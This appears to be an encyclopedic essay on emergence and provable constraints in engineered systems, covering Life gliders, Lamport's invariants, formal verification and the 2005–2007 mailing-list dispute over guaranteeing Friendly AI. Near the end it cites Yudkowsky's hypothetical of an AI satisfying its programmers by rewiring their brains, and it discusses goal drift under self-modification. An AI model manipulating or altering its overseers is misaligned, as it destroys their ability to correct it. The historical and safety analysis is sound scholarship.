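# Emergent properties in engineered systems and whether they can be provably constrained

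## What an emergent property is and what it means to constrain one

An emergent property is a property of a whole system that none of its parts has alone and that results from their interaction. A traffic jam, for example, belongs to no single car, and it can drift backwards along a road while every car in it drives forwards. A standard artificial example is the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway devised and *Scientific American* popularized in 1970. It is simple enough to work through by hand, and people have used it in arguments about emergence ever since.

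### Gliders in the Game of Life

The Game of Life has no players and runs on an endless grid of square cells, each live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. At each step, called a generation, all the cells change together according to one rule. A live cell stays live if it has two or three live neighbours and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three live neighbours and otherwise stays dead. The rule is local because a cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its neighbours. The starting pattern and the rule together determine everything that follows.

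Take five live cells and write each as (column, row), counting columns from the left and rows from the top. Over four generations they change like this:

| Generation | Live cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | (2,1) (3,2) (1,3) (2,3) (3,3) |
| 1 | (1,2) (3,2) (2,3) (3,3) (2,4) |
| 2 | (3,2) (1,3) (3,3) (2,4) (3,4) |
| 3 | (2,2) (3,3) (4,3) (2,4) (3,4) |
| 4 | (3,2) (4,3) (2,4) (3,4) (4,4) |

In the first step, cells (2,1) and (1,3) die because each has only one live neighbour. The other three live cells each have two or three live neighbours and survive. Two dead cells, (1,2) and (2,4), each have exactly three live neighbours and come alive. The same counting gives the remaining rows.

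By generation 4 the original shape is back with every coordinate one higher, which puts it one cell to the right and one cell down. It shifts this way every four generations unless something else on the board interferes. Richard Guy, who was working with Conway, spotted this pattern in 1969, and it became known as the glider. The cells themselves cannot move. The rule deals only with a cell and the number of its live neighbours, and it contains nothing about gliders, direction or speed.

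### What people mean by "emergent"

On the loosest reading, a property is emergent if the whole has it and no part does. The glider's motion qualifies, but so does almost everything else. Chalmers (1990) pointed out in *Thoughts on emergence*, a note posted to an internet discussion group, that file cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of emergent properties by this test. So does an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Requiring the property to result from interaction may exclude the deck of cards, but not the XOR gate.

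Chalmers considered several narrower definitions and preferred two. In the core cases, simple mechanisms combined in simple ways produce complex and interesting behaviour. More generally, a system designed on certain principles has interesting properties that were not among the designer's goals. One of his examples, from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, is a shared computer that becomes overloaded at around 35 users, though the number 35 appears nowhere in its design. The complicated behaviour of a program in COBOL, an old business programming language, is not emergent, because a programmer put the complications in.

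Emergence in this sense depends partly on the observer, as Chalmers accepted. A designer who has already seen gliders will not find them surprising. Surprise is therefore a poor starting point for a proof, though it is still a good warning sign for an engineer.

Under the firmer definition in Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997), a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the local rule and the starting conditions but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. His example is the R-pentomino, another pattern of five live cells. It grows irregularly, throwing off gliders and debris, and nobody knows a shortcut for predicting whether it will keep growing forever. People ran it and found that it settles down after 1,103 generations, and its population stays at 116 live cells from then on.

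The glider's motion fails this test. Calculating four steps by hand is enough to show that a lone glider will be a million cells further right and a million further down after four million generations, so nobody has to simulate them. But Bedau noted that, in general, one has to run the simulation to find out whether a random scatter of live cells will soon produce a glider.

Bedau required that no shortcut exist, not even an undiscovered one, but for the R-pentomino he could say only that nobody had found one. For engineering purposes, it is usually enough that no shortcut is known, since an undiscovered one can't help someone decide whether to switch a machine on. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, applied the label "weak" to anything unexpected given the low-level rules. The glider's motion is unexpected but easy to derive, so it is weakly emergent by Chalmers's definition but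 not by Bedau's.

A property is strongly emergent if no one could deduce it, even with complete knowledge of the parts and their rules and unlimited computing power. Chalmers believes consciousness is the only clear case. Bedau found the notion "uncomfortably like magic" and doubted that science had any use for it. He observed that philosophers defending its scientific value all cited the same papers by two authors, and that most of those papers were about 25 years old.

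Chalmers wrote in 1990 that people who speak favourably of emergence rarely mean the strong kind, although someone always takes them to mean it. Engineers can also set strong emergence aside because a computer's behaviour follows from its program, its inputs and any random numbers it draws, so software cannot be strongly emergent. If it were, no proof that started from the parts could cover the emergent behaviour. The open question for engineers is about weak emergence, where the behaviour does follow from the parts but nobody can work it out in advance.

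### What someone can prove about such a system

Weak emergence rules out a shortcut for deriving one particular fact about a system. Other facts about the same system may still be provable, and some of them are more useful.

The most demanding statement about a system gives its exact state at a given time. In Conway's Game of Life, we can work this out for a lone glider without running it, but we have to run the R-pentomino to find its state.

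Often we only need to know that a system never crosses some limit. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) calls this a safety property, meaning that something will not happen. In its example, two programs share a buffer with room for a fixed number of messages. One program adds messages unless the buffer is full, and the other removes them unless it is empty. Each runs at its own speed, so nobody can say how many messages will be waiting at a given moment. Lamport proved that the number never falls below zero or exceeds the capacity. Similar limits hold in Life, even for the R-pentomino, because no pattern can spread by more than one cell per generation.

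A system can satisfy many safety properties by doing nothing. An idle program, for example, never overfills a buffer. So engineers also want to prove that something must happen, such as that a program will finish if its input is correct. Lamport called this a liveness property, and proving one requires extra assumptions. Suppose one program adds messages to a buffer and another collects them. If the computer gives every turn to the first program, the second never collects any. Lamport had to exclude such runs before he could prove liveness, although they don't violate safety properties.

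When chance plays a part, a proof may instead bound a probability. Suppose two devices share a radio channel, and in each round each device picks one of two time slots at random. They clash with probability 1/2, so they clash ten times in a row with probability 1/1024. Nobody can predict a single pick, but the figure is exact as long as the picks are independent. Estimating a probability by counting outcomes is weaker than proving it. Bedau described running many random Life boards and recording how often a glider soon appears. This gives a good estimate but proves nothing about the boards nobody ran.

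A system is provably constrained if someone can prove that the system as modelled stays within stated limits in every run, whatever else it does.

### Invariants

A system usually has far too many possible runs to list, so the standard approach is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every allowed step preserves. An invariant holds at every point in every run, by mathematical induction on the system's steps.

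Lamport (2009), in *Teaching Concurrency*, gave a two-line example. Arrange any number of processes in a ring and number them in order. Each process i has a variable x[i], which starts at 0, and a variable y[i], which starts blank. Each process runs these two lines and stops:

```
x[i] := 1
y[i] := x[i-1]
```

Each process sets its own x to 1 and then copies its neighbour's x into its own y. Process 0 copies from the last process, which closes the ring. The processes' lines may be interleaved in any way, but when all the processes have stopped, at least one y equals 1.

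With three processes there are eight conceivable results. Seven can occur, depending on the order, and only the result with three zeros is impossible. For example, running process 1 first, then 0, then 2 leaves the y values at 0, 0 and 1. This limit isn't written anywhere in the program, and it is a property of the ring as a whole, since any single process can end up with a 0.

There is a quick argument for it. By the time the last process writes its y, every x is already 1, so that process must copy a 1. Lamport thought that an engineer who stops there has not fully understood the program, because what a process does depends on the current state and not on who went before. The real reason is an invariant, and he left it to his readers to find. A reader's comment on Surfing Complexity's *inductive invariants* (2018), a blog post about the puzzle, supplies one. It has two parts:

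- Any process that has written its y has already set its x to 1.
- If every x is 1, then some y is either still blank or equal to 1.

Both parts hold at the start, when every y is blank and every x is 0. When a process sets its x to 1, its own y is still blank, so there is a blank y even if every x is now 1. When a process writes its y, its own x is already 1, so if every other x is also 1, the value it copies is 1. These are the only steps, so both parts always hold. When all the processes have stopped, every y has a value, so every x is 1. Some y must therefore be blank or equal to 1, and since none is blank, at least one y is 1.

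Ten processes can interleave their lines in about 2.4 quadrillion ways. The argument above covers all of them by checking two kinds of step, and it works equally well for ten million processes.

The hard part is finding the invariant. The limit an engineer cares about is usually too weak to be one by itself. Surfing Complexity describes a counter that starts at 1 or 2 and goes down by 1 as long as it is above 0. The counter never becomes negative, but the condition "the counter is not negative" also allows a state in which the counter is 0 and the program is about to subtract, which would make it −1. The program never reaches that state, but the proof has to show this. One way is to strengthen the condition by adding that the counter is at least 1 whenever the program is about to subtract.

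### Models and specifications

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer's help, that a model of a system meets its specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Model checking, one form of verification, examines every reachable state of the model. A computer can do that for a ring of ten processes but not for rings of every size, so an invariant is useful for proving that a property holds for all of them.

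A proof of this kind covers the model and the specification, and either can be wrong. For the ring program, Lamport modeled a run as a single sequence of steps, in which each write takes effect for every process at once. The theorem is true of that model, but many real processors don't fit it because they hold a new value briefly in a private buffer before the rest of the machine can read it. On such hardware, unless the programmer takes precautions, two processes can each set their own x to 1, read the other's old 0, and leave both y values at 0.

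*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an article for the verification company Runtime Verification, collects recent failures of both sorts. In one, an AI system wrote a formal model of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The real code replaces a server's old vote when a new one arrives, but the model kept both. A valid proof about that model could still mislead anyone running ZooKeeper. In a benchmark the article cites, models written by leading AI systems scored close to 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code.

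In one example of a bad specification, researchers gave an AI tool a deliberately false step to formalise: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The correct value is 45.) The tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and any statement follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a provable theorem.

Proofs are still valuable. Tolmach and Klaus also point to seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code. A computer has checked a proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires on every input, which testing could never establish. Proofs are also becoming much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes'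 *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees are limited to particular test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a modelled processor and operating system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the method but takes little comfort from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people mean such different things by the phrase. It helps to ask which property someone proved, and for which model of the system.

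### The question for general AI

In the mid-2000s these questions became urgent for a small group of people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can. Some expected intelligence to emerge from the interaction of many simple parts, while others wanted guarantees about what the machine would do before anyone ran it. The Singularity Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organisation (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), aimed to build what it called Friendly AI, an advanced AI whose goals reliably stay good for people. If people can learn what a machine will do only by running it, they will discover too late that it is dangerous.

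The central question is whether a system can be unpredictable in detail and still provably constrained. The ring of processes is both. Nobody can predict which of the seven results will occur without knowing the order of the steps, but we can prove that the eighth never will. However, the ring has a one-line specification and fixed local rules, whereas nobody has an exact statement of "good for people", and a machine that learns changes its own behaviour as it runs.

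## The dispute among builders of general AI over emergence and guarantees, 2005–2007

The dispute took place mostly by email, and many of the messages went to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI and its consequences. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran the company Novamente, expected a sense of self to emerge in the system he was building. Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, thought that any working mind would probably have behaviour that nobody could derive from its parts, and that this ruled out guarantees. Yudkowsky and Michael Wilson, an AI developer who shared many of the Singularity Institute's views, wanted proofs about an AI's goals before anyone switched it on.

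The two sides largely agreed on what emergence was. Goertzel called an emergent phenomenon unpredictable if predicting it from the parts was possible in principle but required an extremely difficult computation. Wilson (2005), in *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, quoted this definition without disputing it. The definition is close to Bedau's weak emergence, and neither side's case relied on strong emergence.

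### What Goertzel designed and what he left to emerge

Goertzel (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Analysis of Focused Cognition*, explained why he distrusted simpler plans than his own. Some designers try to use one mechanism, such as logical inference, for everything, though it may be poor at learning procedures or recognising patterns. Others draw a diagram of the mind and put a plausible algorithm in each box. Goertzel thought intelligence would not emerge from such an assembly unless someone had designed and tuned the algorithms to work together.

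The designers of his system, also called Novamente, therefore wrote a memory made of linked nodes, along with processes for probabilistic inference, evolutionary learning, forming concepts and dividing up the system's attention. They also planned to teach the system in a simulated world. They did not write a self, Goertzel's term for the model that a system builds of itself. He believed that a self, like the shifting focus of attention, would probably work well only if it emerged from the other processes acting together.

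He also suggested how this might happen. In what he called forward synthesis, the system combines the items it is attending to and keeps the most promising results. In backward synthesis, it searches its memory for items that would combine to produce the ones it already has, which amounts to looking for an explanation. The system alternates between the two:

```
S(t+1) = B( F( S(t) + I(t) ) )
```

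Here S(t) is part of the system's knowledge at time t, I(t) is the input from outside, F is forward synthesis and B is backward synthesis. After carrying out several actions, the system uses backward synthesis to infer what kind of system would act that way. It then uses forward synthesis to choose new actions based on that model, and these actions become further evidence about itself. Goertzel hypothesized that after many rounds the model would stop changing much. He called the result an attractor, a state or group of states that a process settles into, but he admitted that the term did not strictly apply, because a self can shift a good deal over a long period.

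In a talk published in a Terasem journal, Goertzel (2007) described a simpler ingredient. If the system often uses its nodes for "cat", "mouse", "tail" and "furry" together, a process called map encapsulation creates a new node for the whole group, which the system can then use in reasoning. This turns a pattern in the system's activity into an item in its memory. Goertzel thought reflective awareness could follow if this kind of feedback worked.

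Goertzel described the emergence of self and attention in Novamente as "hypothesized, not yet observed in experiments". He also made a broader conjecture about what any human-level system would need, and thought proving it would take mathematics well beyond anything that existed. In 2007 he placed Novamente at the infantile stage of a developmental scale based on the psychologist Jean Piaget's work. He estimated that building an artificial baby in a simulated world would take another seven to ten person-years.

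The designers could not leave the system's goals to emerge in the same way. *Novamente goal system*, an SL4 message from 2002, describes how to make Friendliness the top goal. The designers add a node named MaximizeFriendliness, keep it permanently active, and encourage the system to represent its other goals as subgoals of that one. A major weakness, according to the message, is that the goal might not remain stable once the system starts modifying itself. Goertzel speculated in 2006 that an AI able to rewrite itself might never have a stable self at all, and that people would almost surely be unable to understand its psychology. His plan was a possible way to build a mind, but it did not provably limit what that mind would do.

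### Loosemore's argument from complex systems

Loosemore (2005) gave SL4 the fullest version of his argument in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, posted on 7 September 2005. He began with systems made of many simple units that exchange messages and adapt. Most of these behave chaotically, and some lock into a single state soon after they start. He reserved the term "complex system" for the few with regular global behaviour that nobody can derive mathematically from their local rules.

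The argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Some systems of simple, adaptive, interacting units have global regularities that do not appear to be derivable from their local rules by any mathematical analysis.
2. This is more than a temporary gap in knowledge. Problems that mathematicians can solve analytically are a tiny corner of all the problems anyone can write down, and many of the rest are impossible to solve in this way.
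3. A working AGI has to learn, form its own concepts and connect them to the world. The parts that do this interact and adapt, so the whole is very probably a complex system.
4. Its designers therefore cannot assume that they know its global behaviour from its local rules. They have to build a complete version and let it grow up in a real environment.
5. Absolute guarantees that it will be Friendly are impossible.

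Loosemore supported the second premise with the Game of Life. He asked whether anyone could find a function that takes Conway's rule and returns descriptions of all the regular forms, including gliders and the patterns that fire them. He was sure that no such function exists.

Loosemore mainly criticised the Bayesian approach to AI that Yudkowsky favoured. A Bayesian reasoner holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed mathematical rule when evidence arrives. Loosemore thought that some AI designers had noticed that good reasoning ought to look Bayesian from the outside, then assumed that the mechanisms inside must be Bayesian too. He argued that a system built on this assumption might do well for a while on knowledge its programmers had prepared, then gradually stop working. He compared building such a system to covering a gently curved surface with flat tiles, which works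 on a small patch because the patch is nearly flat, but fails as the tiling extends.

The next day, Loosemore (2005) added in *Re: The Relevance of Complex Systems* that a Bayesian AGI would have the same character at the local and global levels. He wrote that it would be a "freak", because researchers had studied vast numbers of adaptive systems and had never seen a complex one like that. He asked anyone who disagreed to build a system that formed more and more abstract concepts in fields far from its original programming, without any mechanism likely to make it complex.

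Loosemore knew this was an argument from experience. When he reposted it a year later in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), he included a postscript saying he saw "overwhelming indications" that a full Bayesian AGI would be complex, but allowing that this "might not be the case".

### Yudkowsky's demand for one useful prediction

Yudkowsky doubted that the field was worth his time to study. In the message that provoked the essay, which Loosemore copied below his text, Yudkowsky asked for one example of a technical understanding from chaos theory that helped people predict specific observable outcomes better than chance. He said he would put the subject at the top of his reading list if someone made a good enough case. Loosemore replied that chaos theory has no relevance to AI and that he had been talking about complex systems all along.

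The demand was reasonable even after that correction, because Loosemore wanted people to abandon a research programme because of this theory. But it did not quite fit his central claim, which was that a certain kind of prediction is unavailable. A successful prediction would not be the natural evidence for that. He did make one testable forecast, that Bayesian systems would stop working as they moved beyond prepared knowledge, but nobody had a complete system to test it on. Two weeks later, Wilson noted that no one had answered Yudkowsky with a real example of complexity theory doing something useful.

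Yudkowsky also denied that he had confused a description with a mechanism. He wrote that he used Bayesian theory to measure how powerful an intelligence is. He compared this to measuring aerodynamic lift, which is different from knowing how to build an aeroplane but very helpful to someone trying to build one. He then offered a bet that if Loosemore named three subtleties of real-world intelligence, he would explain how AIXI could handle them. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learner, and running it would take infinite computing power.

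Loosemore answered with an analogy from astronomy. Followers of Ptolemy explained the motion of the planets with epicycles, which are circles moving on other circles. They could have met any challenge by adding more circles and still been wrong about what moves the planets. Yudkowsky replied that ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler. He said that even someone who had to approximate ellipses with epicycles, because ellipses took too much computation, would do better work by remembering that the planets move in ellipses.

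Loosemore then clarified that his complaint was about machines that someone could build, and that he had never said an infinitely large Bayesian computer would fail at anything. Yudkowsky could not use AIXI to answer that complaint, since it shows what ideal reasoning would look like but does not guarantee that an approximation requiring little computation will behave similarly.

The two men disagreed strongly about method. Yudkowsky accepted that people sometimes build technology without understanding it, but he was trying to build Friendly AI, not just any AI. He had therefore "utterly abjured and renounced" his old ideas of "blind exploration" and meant to understand exactly what he was doing before he did it. In an August 2007 essay, he also attacked the word "emergence" itself, arguing that it explains nothing.

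### Wilson's narrower guarantee

Wilson gave a more detailed answer on 20 September 2005, speaking mainly for himself and to a lesser extent for the Singularity Institute. He agreed with Loosemore that predicting everything an AGI would do is impossible, but he didn't need to predict particular actions or thoughts. He required only that the system's goals, or more exactly the outcomes it works towards, never drift out of a certain region. He was happy to have "all kinds of emergence" as long as it stayed "within the overall constraints", although he expected much less of it than most people did.

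He insisted on this much because he thought the goals of a system that changes itself would otherwise be highly unpredictable. He added that people who are confident something will work, but have no technical argument for why, are usually wrong.

He proposed to get the guarantee by restricting how components can interact. If every component is rational in a precise sense, and the designers combine components only in approved ways, then the combination is rational too. He did not have space to define "rational" fully, but a numerical example illustrates the general idea. If each component takes in a number and never puts out a larger one, then a chain of such components, however long, never does either. But if two components receive the same number and their outputs are added, the total can be twice the input. The whole system is guaranteed to share the property of its parts only if the designers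 forbid that kind of connection.

Engineers can sometimes arrange for properties to carry over from the local level to the global one, which bears directly on Loosemore's remark about freaks. Loosemore could reply that a system arranged this way would be neither complex in his sense nor intelligent. Wilson said that these restrictions had at first seemed to rule out every powerful technique he knew, including genetic algorithms and neural networks whose connections change as they run. After some research he came to believe that all of them had acceptable replacements, but he offered this only as a personal opinion.

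Wilson also conceded that neither he nor the Singularity Institute claimed their way was the only way to build AGI, and wrote that they would sleep better if it were. It seemed "entirely possible" to him to build an AI by emergence, given enough brute force, neuroscience or luck. He thought doing so was a very bad idea, because the result would probably be hostile to human goals. The two sides therefore agreed that emergence could produce intelligence. If anything, this made guarantees more urgent, since someone else might build AGI first without them.

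### Whether the argument rules out a guarantee

Loosemore may well have been right that no function will ever list all the regular forms in Life. People can still prove things about particular forms without a general theory of Life. For example, a two-by-two block of live cells with nothing else nearby will stay as it is forever. Each live cell has three live neighbours, so it survives, and each dead cell beside the block has at most two, so none comes alive.

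Even if nobody can derive a system's global behaviour, it may still be possible to prove a limit on it. For example, a thousand adaptive units might jointly choose a speed for a motor, while a few lines of code replace any choice above 10 with 10. The setting will never exceed 10, whatever patterns emerge among the units, provided that the units can neither alter that code nor control the motor some other way.

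Engineers also choose what they build, so they need only one intelligent design whose important properties they can prove, not a method of proof that works for every complex system. Loosemore's conclusion follows only if every workable design is complex in the respects that matter for safety, and he never showed this. He claimed less in print. His 2007 paper *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology*, one of two he later cited when a critic accused him of offering no argument, calls it arguable that intelligent systems must involve some amount of complexity. Wilson had already accepted some complexity, since he expected a safe AGI to be complex in certain respects and not in others, as he thought many existing technologies were.

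Friendliness is a much broader property than a limit on a motor, however, and Loosemore had a serious point about learning. Even if designers prove that a system's top goal will always read "protect people", the system still has to learn from experience what counts as a person. If that category drifts until it excludes infants or includes shop mannequins, the goal's effect changes even though its wording does not. Loosemore expected complexity to appear in this part of a system, where learning connects internal symbols to things in the world. A useful proof would have to cover that part or show that it cannot cause harm.

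Wilson separated the question of what a Friendly AI's goals should be from the question of how to verify that a system keeps whatever goals it has. The separation is sensible, but it leaves open how anyone would verify a goal whose meaning depends on concepts the system is still learning.

Wilson's side did not have a workable design either. He thought verification was probably possible for systems with unlimited computing power. He said "the critical question" was whether any practical design could meet the same requirements. He was working on it and knew of nobody else who was. He planned a demonstration and wished he had more resources for it. He also wished Yudkowsky would publish more.

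A month later Loosemore dismissed the effort as armchair speculation. Wilson replied on 24 October 2005 in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* (Wilson, 2005). He admitted that he had no workable theory of Friendly AI and was not working on one, but argued that formal theories of this kind take years of preliminary work and said he could see the Singularity Institute making steady progress. At that point Loosemore had not shown that a guarantee was impossible, and Wilson had not shown that anyone could provide one for a machine that would actually run.

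### Loosemore's experimental method

Loosemore had little patience with proof. "Proofs are for mathematicians," he wrote in October 2005. He thought proving something about how an AGI would behave made as much sense as proving that no tree could ever naturally evolve a red smiley face on every leaf. Earlier the same day, in the same thread, *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, Wilson (2005) had argued that AGIs suited to formal verification would look more like software than like organisms. That is a fair reply as far as it goes, since a program, unlike a tree, can be designed so that people can prove things about it.

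Loosemore wanted a large programme of experiments instead. Even if nobody can calculate how local mechanisms produce global behaviour, researchers can vary the mechanisms and record what happens. He proposed software that would let someone with no special programming skill build 100 cognitive systems, each with its own local mechanisms. The researcher would feed them all the same data, compare their inner workings side by side, finish within a week and start on the next 100.

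In the 2007 paper, Loosemore made this the basis of a new way of doing AI research, which he named "theoretical psychology". He argued that systematic experiments should replace the search for an analytic link between mechanisms and performance. He reported that the few earlier attempts at something similar had quickly produced impressive results.

Wilson thought the approach was neither new nor practical. He pointed out that researchers had been trying mixtures of local mechanisms for at least two decades. His best example was Eurisko, a self-modifying program by Douglas Lenat, who tested hundreds of heuristics (rules of thumb) in search of a combination that worked. Loosemore asked him to name one case in which someone had systematically varied the mechanisms of complete AGI systems to see which were stable. Wilson could not, but he pointed out that nobody had built even one complete AGI.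 Both were right. Researchers had done plenty of trial and error, but no one had run the controlled comparison Loosemore had in mind, and no one could have run it on complete AGI systems.

Wilson also doubted the figure of 100 designs a week. People can invent and enter only so much detail in that time, so the designs would have to be either very simple or very similar, and researchers would search the space of possible minds very coarsely or very slowly. The plan might succeed if intelligence came in modules and someone had already built all the right ones, but then building the modules would be the hard part.

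The method is also hard to reconcile with Loosemore's own premises. Experiments on small systems are useful for safety only if the results carry over to larger ones. If a change in local mechanisms can alter global behaviour in ways nobody can derive, so can an increase in size or a move to a new environment. Testing 100 systems would reveal a lot about those systems, but researchers would still need a reason to expect the same behaviour from a much more capable machine, and the argument from complex systems makes such reasons harder to find.

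### Wilson's hybrid theory

Wilson had said from the start that if full verification turned out to be impossible, he would accept the best probabilistic methods available, perhaps after first using technology to make people more intelligent. In 2006, on a separate mailing list called Singularity, he sketched a position between full proof and no proof.

In his hybrid theory, designers first prove constraints that limit how the system can behave. They then calculate the probability that it will stay Friendly within those limits, possibly using experimental evidence. "Hybrid" describes the theory used to check the machine, not the machine itself. For instance, designers might prove that a program cannot change its own goal code, which would rule out one kind of failure, and then estimate the remaining risk by testing how often the program misjudges what people want.

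Matt Mahoney, another member of the list, thought this was still too risky. An AGI could write a more powerful AGI, which could write another, and so on. "You cannot make a mistake anywhere along the chain," he wrote. Wilson largely agreed and named errors that compound as a system modifies itself as one of the biggest problems with relying on probabilities.

He also worried that people make serious mistakes when they reason about probability, even with formal tools. He warned that carelessly mixing formal and informal controls could be worse than using informal controls alone, because the formal part might let the system analyse and rewrite itself as a whole, and so override whatever limited protection the informal part provided. He still considered a hybrid almost certainly better than relying on emergence, and a full proof, with several layers of redundancy, better than either.

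This brought Wilson closer to Loosemore than the tone of their messages suggests. Loosemore had ruled out "absolute guarantees" but had called other indications of Friendliness "a different matter", and the hybrid theory allows for such indications. They still disagreed about how much of the system a proof could cover, and neither had a design they could use to test this.

### Stability from many weak constraints

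Loosemore proposed to solve the safety problem by engineering the AI's motivation. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, from August 2005, Loosemore (2005) assumed that an AI would have an intelligence and, underneath it, a separate motivational system that determined what the intelligence felt compelled to do. By October he was proposing experiments in which researchers would put different motivational systems into small artificial minds, let these interact in simple virtual worlds, and watch how they cooperated and responded to threats. The researchers might also track the systems' "thoughts" for signs of breakdown.

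Wilson found this the most reasonable part of the proposal, but also "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic". He thought trial and error could not produce a stable Friendly motivation and would probably get everyone killed. He added that research on human biases was strong evidence that human-like minds were a bad place to start.

Loosemore (2011) later explained why he expected stability. *Safety of human-like motivation systems* described human thought as the work of a swarm of simple agents, each of which keeps adjusting itself to fit its neighbours. He called this process weak constraint relaxation. No single constraint has to be satisfied, but the swarm keeps moving towards states that satisfy the constraints better. Outside influences fix the state of some agents, as light falling on the retina does, and the rest settle around them. The motivational system works similarly, as a diffuse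 collection of agents that pushes the whole system towards wanting certain things.

From this he drew three conclusions about an AGI that started out with broad empathy for people:

- It could develop only those new ideas about how to behave that were consistent with its original motivation.
- If it had the chance to redesign itself, it would choose to keep that motivation, so its goals would not drift.
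- A random fault, such as a cosmic ray striking its hardware, would be very unlikely to leave it with violent motives. He compared this to a cosmic ray giving someone a working third arm.

He did not think humans were safe, but he blamed this on modules for selfishness and aggression that evolution had added, which he thought engineers could simply leave out.

The idea is attractive because spreading a goal over many constraints protects it against isolated accidents. Suppose a system has 1,000 constraints, each of which adds one penalty point when violated, and the system always moves towards a lower total. A hostile plan that violates 400 of them adds 400 points. If a fault deletes one constraint, the plan still adds at least 399.

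By the same arithmetic, this is not a guarantee, because each constraint is weak and others can outweigh it. If a constraint against deceiving people is worth five points, the system will violate it whenever honesty would violate other constraints worth six. An invariant, by contrast, holds at every step, whatever else is at stake. Redundancy also does little against mistakes that many constraints share. If the system learned all 1,000 constraints from the same misleading examples, they will reinforce the same mistakes.

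Loosemore inferred the stability of a whole mind from how its small parts interact, although he had told Yudkowsky in 2005 that nobody was entitled to make that kind of inference. He was equally confident about removing the selfish and aggressive modules, but his earlier argument gives no reason to expect that the remaining system would otherwise behave as before. Experiments might have supported his view, but his 2011 message reports none.

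In a later paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) contrasted his "swarm relaxation" design with what he called Canonical Logical AI, which stores knowledge and goals as explicit statements and tries to maximise a numerical score. In a swarm design, many elements would share each goal, which would greatly reduce the risk of a single point of failure. He counted about seven billion examples of general intelligence of the swarm kind, meaning people, and none of the logical kind. This is good evidence that swarm systems can be intelligent but little evidence that they are safe, since he also held that humans are not safe.

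The same paper quotes a reply from Yudkowsky that applies however an AI's motivation is designed. Loosemore had suggested that an AI could include code to check its goals against its programmers' intentions. Yudkowsky had considered this in 2011 and agreed that checking was a good idea, but he warned that an AI told to satisfy its programmers might find that rewiring their brains satisfied them better than any correction to its code.

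Loosemore thought this incoherent, because an AI bound to consult its programmers before acting would not rewire them first, and one that knew its reasoning was fallible would not ignore their protests. This is persuasive if the AI's motivation gives enough weight to consulting people and to its own fallibility. That depends on the people who build it, so Loosemore's reply assumes they have already got a large part of the motivation right.

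### Goertzel's doubts about provable Friendliness

Goertzel also came to doubt that anyone could prove an AI Friendly, but for different reasons. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) wrote that they currently thought provably Friendly AI "is not achievable", though they would love to be wrong. They saw three obstacles. The proof would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also require an exact definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have long struggled to formalise human morality. If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, it would also need a formal model of the physical world, and there is no complete and consistent theory of physics.

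These objections do not depend on minds being complex systems, and they are harder to answer than Loosemore's. The lack of a definition is more serious than the shortage of mathematics. The shortage may be temporary, but no proof can make up for a specification that nobody knows how to write. Designers could avoid the problem of modelling the world by proving only what happens inside the machine, for example that its goals never change, which is close to what Wilson had asked for in 2005. But such a proof would not cover what the machine's actions do to anyone.

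Goertzel and Pitt added that people seem unlikely to be able to predict with strong certainty how beings far more intelligent than themselves will behave. Wilson would have agreed, since he wanted certainty only about goals.

They proposed to improve the odds that an AI would be Friendly rather than prove that it would be. Their nine suggestions included teaching an AGI ethics through rich interaction suited to its stage of development, giving it a stable hierarchy of goals, and keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. They also recommended developing advanced AGI sooner, before cheap and powerful infrastructure allowed less scrupulous groups to rush ahead. They aimed for an AI "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly". A 70 percent chance of success would arguably meet that standard, which is modest for a technology they thought might wipe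 out humanity.

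## The objection that emergence explains nothing

Yudkowsky published *The Futility of Emergence* on the blog Overcoming Bias on 26 August 2007, about two years after the mailing-list argument over guarantees. The essay is now on LessWrong. Yudkowsky accepted that wholes can have properties that their parts lack, but he objected to people giving "emergence" as the explanation for those properties.

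Yudkowsky had already written about failed explanations from the history of science. Eighteenth-century chemists explained fire by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, and vitalists explained life by a special force in living matter. Some readers complained that abandoned theories are easy to mock in hindsight, so he named emergence as a current idea that he thought had the same flaw.

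### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky accepted the phrase "emerges from" if a specific model follows it. Physicists can say that gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime because general relativity describes how this happens, and anyone can judge that theory on its merits. But nobody would accept "gravity is an arising phenomenon" as a theory of gravity. He thought that calling intelligence "an emergent phenomenon" and stopping there explains just as little.

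In the Game of Life, for example, we can reasonably say that the glider's motion emerges from Conway's rule, because anyone can apply the rule and work out where the glider will go. Someone who says only that the glider moves "because of emergence" hasn't told us which way it goes or how fast.

Yudkowsky also thought the word "emergence" was far too broad. By the usual definition, a system's high-level behaviour is emergent if it arises from the interaction of many low-level elements. That covers everything larger than a quark, one of the smallest known particles. He imagined someone pointing to a market crash and saying "It's not a quark!", which is true but does not explain the crash.

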